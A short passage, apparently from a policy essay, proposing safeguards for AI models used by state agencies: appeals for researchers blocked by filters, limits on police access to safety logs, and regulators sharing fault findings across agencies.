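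Civilian users would need protection from both sets of rules. Researchers blocked by a filter would need a quick way to appeal, and police should not be able to search safety logs for evidence of unrelated crimes. The regulator would also have to review each limit on access as downloadable models caught up with restricted ones, and drop any limit that only inconvenienced honest users.

The people supervising the model and the people supervising its uses would have to share their findings. If a defence lawyer discovered that a model attributed threats to the wrong people, the regulator should test for the fault and warn every agency using the same weights, including those on classified networks.
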